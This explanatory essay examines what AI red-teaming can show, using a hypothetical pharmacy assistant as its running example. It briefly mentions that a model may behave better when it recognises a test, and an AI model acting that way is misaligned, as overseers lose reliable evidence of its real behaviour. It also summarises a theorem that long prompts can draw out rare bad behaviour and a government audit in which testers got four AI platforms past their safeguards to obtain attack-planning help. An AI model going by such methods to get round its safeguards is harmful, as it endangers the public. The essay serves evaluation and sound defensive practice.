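One reproducible failure proves that a flaw exists. If an assistant reveals a stranger's prescriptions, and does so again when an engineer repeats the conversation, a million safe conversations can show only that the failure is uncommon, not that the assistant keeps prescriptions private. Repeating the conversation checks whether the flaw is still there, since a saved transcript proves only that something went wrong once, perhaps on an older version or with a setting that somebody has since changed.

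A thousand failed attacks show only that those attacks failed against that version of the system, with those safeguards, when those people made them and that judge read the replies. A random sample of ordinary conversations can give a likely upper bound on how often customers will meet a failure, but not on how often an attacker can cause one, because the attacker chooses what to send.

Failed attacks are evidence that a system is secure, and the evidence is stronger when the testers are more skilled. Suppose the head of the pharmacy's online service thinks there is a 50% chance that a user can extract another customer's prescriptions. A security specialist who would find a way 60% of the time, if one existed, spends 20 hours looking and finds nothing. The chance that a way exists falls to 29%. If the testers were branch staff who would find it only 10% of the time, and they also found nothing,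 the chance would fall only to 47%.

Nobody knows those detection rates in advance, though planting known flaws in a copy of the assistant would give a rough estimate.

The number of findings is also hard to interpret. If one report lists 40 failures and another lists five, the first product may be worse, or its red team may have been better at finding failures. A company that compares its suppliers by counting their published findings could therefore favor one that tested less thoroughly.

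### Whether an attack always exists

There is a theoretical reason to think an attack may exist even when an exercise finds none. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any bad behaviour that training has made rare but not removed.

The proof treats the model as a mixture of two writers, a well-behaved one who produces nearly all the text and an ill-behaved one who produces a small share α, perhaps one text in a billion. The model continues a prompt in the manner of whichever writer was more likely to have written it. An attacker therefore wants a prompt that the ill-behaved writer might well produce and the well-behaved one almost never would.

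Each sentence of such an opening typically multiplies the odds in favour of the ill-behaved writer by at least e^β, where β measures how easily one can tell the two writers apart. If β is 5, the factor is about 148. If the odds start at one to a billion, four sentences raise them to about one to two, and a fifth raises them to about 72 to one.

Wolf and colleagues score each sentence for behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They prove that some prompt brings the model's average score to within ε of the ill-behaved writer's level, or below it, and that the number of sentences needed is no more than about

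(1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

With α at one in a billion, β at 5 and ε at 0.1, this comes to 4.9, or five sentences. Because α enters the formula only as a logarithm, making the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds less than a sentence and a half. Having the model write 1,000 answers and show only the best-behaved one adds the same amount.

These results rest on several assumptions:

- *The two writers stay distinguishable.* Any model can be described as a mixture, so that part assumes little. The demanding part is that the ill-behaved writer behaves badly after every possible prompt, and that its text never starts to resemble the other writer's.
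- *The model does not change while people use it.* The proof does not cover methods that adjust the model's internal activity as it answers.
- *Every sentence has a true behaviour score.* In practice, people disagree about what is harmful, and the harm may lie in a whole reply and not in any one sentence.
- *The attacker can obtain text from the ill-behaved writer.* The proof builds its prompts from that text, but nobody can extract the writer from a real model.

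In an experiment, Wolf and colleagues got round the last problem by training a copy of Llama 2, an open model, to behave badly and using the copy's sentences as prompts for the original. The original's behaviour deteriorated after roughly three sentences, close to their calculation. Adding an instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. Llama 2 is long obsolete, and an attacker usually has no such copy of a commercial model.

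Bullwinkel and colleagues say the theorem applies to any output with a non-zero probability. That is broader than what Wolf and colleagues proved, because a model can make a rare mistake without containing a component that always makes it. The theorem fits a model that can slip into a hateful persona better than it fits the pharmacy's patient confusion.

The theorem also does not imply that an attack is easy to find. A five-sentence prompt of 100 tokens is short, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 prompts of that length, and an attacker who knows that one of them works still does not know which. A shorter prompt may also work, because the lengths are upper limits, but the theorem does not show how long it would take to find. It also gives no probability that a customer will type such a prompt by accident, or that anyone will try to find one.

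It also concerns the model, not the product. The pharmacy can put a separate filter on the replies, suspend accounts and limit message length. Wolf and colleagues suggest that length limits might help in theory, since better-behaved models take longer prompts to attack. But if five sentences are enough for an attack, a limit that stopped attackers would also stop a customer from describing her mother's medicines. A team that finds no attack should assume that one probably exists and try to learn how hard it is to find.

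### The covert tests of spring 2026

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, carried out such a search on finished products. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on November 18, describes covert tests of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most used generative AI platforms in April 2026. With experts' help, GAO chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid, and randomly assigned each platform to one of them.

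All four platforms produced feasible information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Each platform's safeguards responded, for example by refusing a request, removing information or suspending an account, but GAO got past them with techniques that were already common. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the information was viable. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), one of those experts commands a fire department's bomb squad.

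These companies had tested their models. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI worked with the UK AI Security Institute between May and August 2025 on safeguards against biological misuse, and gave it models with no guardrails and prototypes of those safeguards. Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to its models and to the classifier it uses to detect jailbreaks. By May 2026, CAISI, the US government's main centre for testing AI models, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

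GAO's result shows that extensive earlier testing had not prevented this kind of misuse. Because GAO used common techniques, the developers cannot easily argue that the attacks were unforeseeable.

The weaknesses GAO found could have remained for several reasons, so they do not prove that the earlier testers were careless, or even that they missed anything. Insurance Journal reports that developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced guardrails, and tests of those versions cannot show whether the full guardrails work. Other testers may have concentrated on biological weapons. Some may have found these same weaknesses and reported them to a developer who released the model anyway, or who blocked one route and left others open. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and GAO's tests cannot show which apply.

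The tests also do not show how often such an attempt would succeed. GAO ran the experiment once on each of the four platforms, and even if the runs were comparable, four successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about one half. Readers cannot use the results to rank the companies, because GAO did not disclose which platform produced which result. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience, so a complete beginner might take much longer than 12 hours or give up.

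It is harder to judge how much the platforms add to the danger. GAO writes on its summary page that the information "wasn't new", but that the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Saving that much time could matter a lot to someone who would otherwise lose interest or get caught. Measuring the effect would take an uplift experiment. Carrying out an attack also takes more than a written plan.

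The companies told GAO that they have improved their models and safeguards since the spring. That may well be true, but nobody has yet confirmed it with tests like the ones that proved the flaws existed. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies that asked for them, so those companies can at least retest the particular routes GAO used.

### Limits that more effort does not remove

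More hours, better testers and cheaper automated attackers would make a clean result more convincing. Some uncertainty would remain however much the pharmacy spent.

After testing ends, attackers can study the finished defences for as long as they like, share what works and use AI models that did not exist during the campaign. A team can repeat its tests with each newly published technique, but it cannot test techniques that have not been invented yet. In a separate briefing on the malicious use of generative AI, GAO reports that NIST and others have found that no AI system can be fully secured.

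A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, so good behaviour during a campaign may not carry over to ordinary use.

Some harms do not appear in any one conversation. Suppose the assistant recommends the same cough medicine to everyone with a dry cough. A pharmacist reading the transcripts would rightly approve each recommendation. But if 50,000 customers follow the advice in the same week, the branches may run out, leaving a patient who can take only that medicine without it. A team that thought of this risk could calculate it from sales figures, but more attacks on the assistant would not reveal it.

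Other harms take time to develop. A customer who gets good answers for a year may stop reading leaflets and asking the pharmacist, so the first wrong answer does more damage than it would have in the first week. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to consider such overreliance, and the ways people might game the product, while it is still being designed. This may improve the design, but finding out whether customers change their habits requires following real customers for months, which testers can't simulate in a short exercise.

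The pharmacy therefore needs other kinds of evidence, such as sales records, incident reports and a survey of regular users. A long-running dispute centres on whether companies use red-teaming as a substitute for that evidence.

### Whether red-teaming is security theatre

Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every worry about AI comes close to security theatre, a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They cite a survey in which 98% of respondents agreed that leading AI labs should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models. Support can be this broad because nobody has settled what red-teaming involves, and it means little if one lab has in mind an afternoon of typing offensive prompts and another has in mind six months of work by chemists.

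The evidence comes from research papers, public comments to NIST and six well-known exercises. Organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six, and only one released its full set of attacks. They usually disclosed what they had spent when they used crowdsourced testers, but not when they used experts. An outsider often could not tell a thorough exercise from a superficial one.

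Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that companies may do effective work privately, so their argument is mainly about what the public can conclude, and on that point it is persuasive. It does not show that the exercises were useless, and several of the campaigns described earlier led to fixes that probably would not have happened otherwise.

In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (2023), Friedler, Singh and colleagues give red-teaming a definite but limited role. They studied the public exercise at DEF CON in 2023, where more than 2,200 people attacked eight language models in 50-minute sessions. The organisers set 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. That challenge drew more than 2,000 submissions, and the model revealed the number in over 1,000 of them. Across all the challenges, the judges accepted about half of the submissions.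 People presumably submitted the conversations they thought had worked, so the acceptance rate was not the share of all attempts that succeeded.

A hidden card number is a good target because everyone can agree whether the model revealed it. Friedler and colleagues contrast this with fairness. Testers can show that a model describes two groups of people differently, but the test doesn't settle whether the difference is unfair. They therefore recommend using red-teaming alongside impact assessments, outside audits and public consultation, and warn against treating it as a "seal of approval".

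However, Friedler and colleagues point out that fixing the 21 challenges in advance kept the exercise from finding unexpected harms, and some participants doubted that it counted as red-teaming at all. The same brief recommends targeting well-defined flaws but also values red-teaming for finding "unknown unknowns". A single exercise can hardly do both well. The pharmacy's division between listed targets and exploratory hours is one way to handle this, provided that the final report keeps the two sets of results apart, because "no successes in 300 attempts" is informative for a listed target but means very little for a search without one.

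Majumdar and colleagues think red-teaming began as a way to question a whole plan, and that in generative AI it has shrunk to collecting clever examples of a model misbehaving. They want teams to examine whole systems and not just models, with lawyers, managers and subject specialists asking what the organisation has done, or failed to do, that could cause a failure in real conditions. They regard the exercise as a performance if nobody tracks the findings, fixes the important problems and checks the fixes.

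GAO's tests partly support them. GAO attacked the finished platforms, including any safeguards that refused requests or suspended users, and so learned something that testing a bare model could not have shown. But it is harder to tell when a wide-ranging review has failed. A company could fill a long report with thoughtful questions without discovering that its assistant leaks prescriptions. The pharmacy needs the review to decide what to attack, and then needs to run those attacks to check whether the review was right.

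### Raising the cost of an attack

Bullwinkel and colleagues mention the scepticism about red-teaming and offer a different way to judge it. They agree that nobody can guarantee an AI system's safety by technical means alone. They point out that the practical aim in computer security is to make a successful attack cost more than the attacker would gain, and they cite Wolf and colleagues as the reason to adopt the same aim for language models. If training makes jailbreaks harder but not impossible, a team should ask how much harder they have become.

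Repeated rounds of attack and repair can make attacks less worthwhile, and so can laws that punish attackers or require every company to meet a minimum standard. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect prompt injection to follow the path of the buffer overflow, an old flaw in which a program writes data beyond the memory set aside for it. Engineers never eliminated buffer overflows, but several layers of defence have made them much less of a problem than they were in the early 2000s.

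This is a better standard than perfection because a team can measure progress against it. Suppose a forged prescription is worth $300 to a forger whose time is worth $20 an hour. If getting the assistant's help takes two hours, the attack costs $40 and is worth making. If a repair raises the time to 30 hours, the attack costs $600 and a sensible forger will try something else.

An attack costs less per use when it can be reused. A forger who uses the same method ten times pays $60 for each prescription, and if he posts it online, the next forger pays almost nothing. The pharmacy therefore has to consider how quickly it would notice and block a published method, as well as how long the first discovery takes.

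The time and money an attack takes are also a poor guide when the attacker does not care much about money. Someone planning mass murder may be willing to spend 12 hours or even 12 weeks on getting help. Making an attack harder still excludes people with less skill or patience, but a developer cannot assume that the gravest attacks will stop being worthwhile to the attacker. The argument also does not apply to accidents, because a customer who receives the wrong dose did not weigh effort against benefit before asking.

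In early 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote that jailbreaking most models took few resources. In GAO's spring 2026 tests, one set of testers got each platform to fail in less than 12 hours. If GAO repeated the exercise next year and equally skilled testers needed 200 hours, that would be good evidence of improvement, even if every platform failed again.

Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI also write that red-teaming is not a "panacea". They list six limitations and risks, including its cost, the harm it can do to testers, the risk that attack methods will spread, and the unfair advantage that early access can give.

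The other two affect how to read a finished report. Findings become outdated as the model and product change, so a report on a version the developer replaced in June is weak evidence about the one customers are using in December. Judging more capable models also takes more knowledge. If a model's chemistry is better than the tester's, a clean result may mean only that the tester did not recognise a dangerous answer.

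Ahmad and colleagues also write that red-teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and some way to hold developers accountable for the findings. Friedler and colleagues would probably agree. The critics and the companies' own red-teamers accept that the practice is useful but insufficient, and they differ mostly over how much a company should have to reveal. When the company alone chooses the tests, judges the answers and decides what to publish, the public has to trust its account of the result.

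### What a report should disclose

Red-teaming exercises have no common reporting standard, and Bullwinkel and colleagues list standardisation as an open question. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that developers might disclose the versions and dates, the categories tested, the testers' backgrounds, and selected examples that influenced decisions. This is a reasonable start, but selected examples cannot show how many attacks failed or how many findings the company left out. Feffer and colleagues go further with questions for the end of an exercise, which cover the resources it used, who will see the results, and who is responsible for repairs.

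The table combines these suggestions with others that follow from the problems discussed so far.

| Disclose | Mistake a reader could otherwise make |
|---|---|
| Version, dates, settings and active safeguards | Applying the result to a later or different product |
| Targets tested, and serious risks left untested | Taking silence about a risk as reassurance |
| Testers' number, skills, hours, access and employer | Treating an afternoon by beginners as a month by experts |
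| Exact instructions and tools | Mistaking a change in the instructions for a change in the product |
| Attempts and successes for each target, the definition of success and the judge's error rates | Comparing success rates that measure different things |
| Why testing stopped | Assuming that the team had run out of failures and not money |
| Severity of each finding, the repair and the result of the retest | Assuming that the company has fixed everything it found |
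| What the report withholds, and why | Taking a selection of findings for all of them |

A company should not publish a working jailbreak or an answer that would help someone make a weapon. It can usually still publish the category and severity of each failure, the number of attempts and successes, and whether the repair held, and give the details to the people who can act on them. GAO did much the same when it withheld sensitive details from readers and shared its findings with the companies on request. But it withheld the platforms' names as well as the methods, so customers cannot tell which product gave which result.

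A company may say that even these figures would help attackers. Occasionally that is right, for example if a low number of hours showed that nobody had examined a particular weakness. An independent reviewer could then read the full report and say publicly whether the summary is fair. The reviewer should not depend on the company for future work.

The report should also make only the claims that its evidence supports. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the pharmacy's testers never managed to obtain another customer's prescriptions. The pharmacy could write:

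> In March, an outside security specialist and two employees spent 30 hours trying to make version 2.3 of our assistant, with its filter on, reveal another customer's prescriptions. None of their 300 attempts succeeded. They wrote only in English and did not upload photographs.

The evidence supports every sentence of that statement, and a reader can see from it that nobody has tested whether the assistant would resist a Polish-speaking attacker.

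The 300 failed attempts cannot support the claim "Our assistant has passed expert red-teaming and keeps your prescriptions private." That claim covers every attacker, every language and every later version, and the word "passed" implies a standard that nobody had set.

The pharmacy could get closer to supporting the broader claim by making its database return only the signed-in customer's records, whatever query the assistant sent. A successful jailbreak then could not reveal other customers' prescriptions from the database. Engineers could check this restriction by reading the code and running an ordinary penetration test. They would still have to look for prescriptions stored elsewhere, such as in old conversation logs, and make sure that nobody could sign in as someone else.
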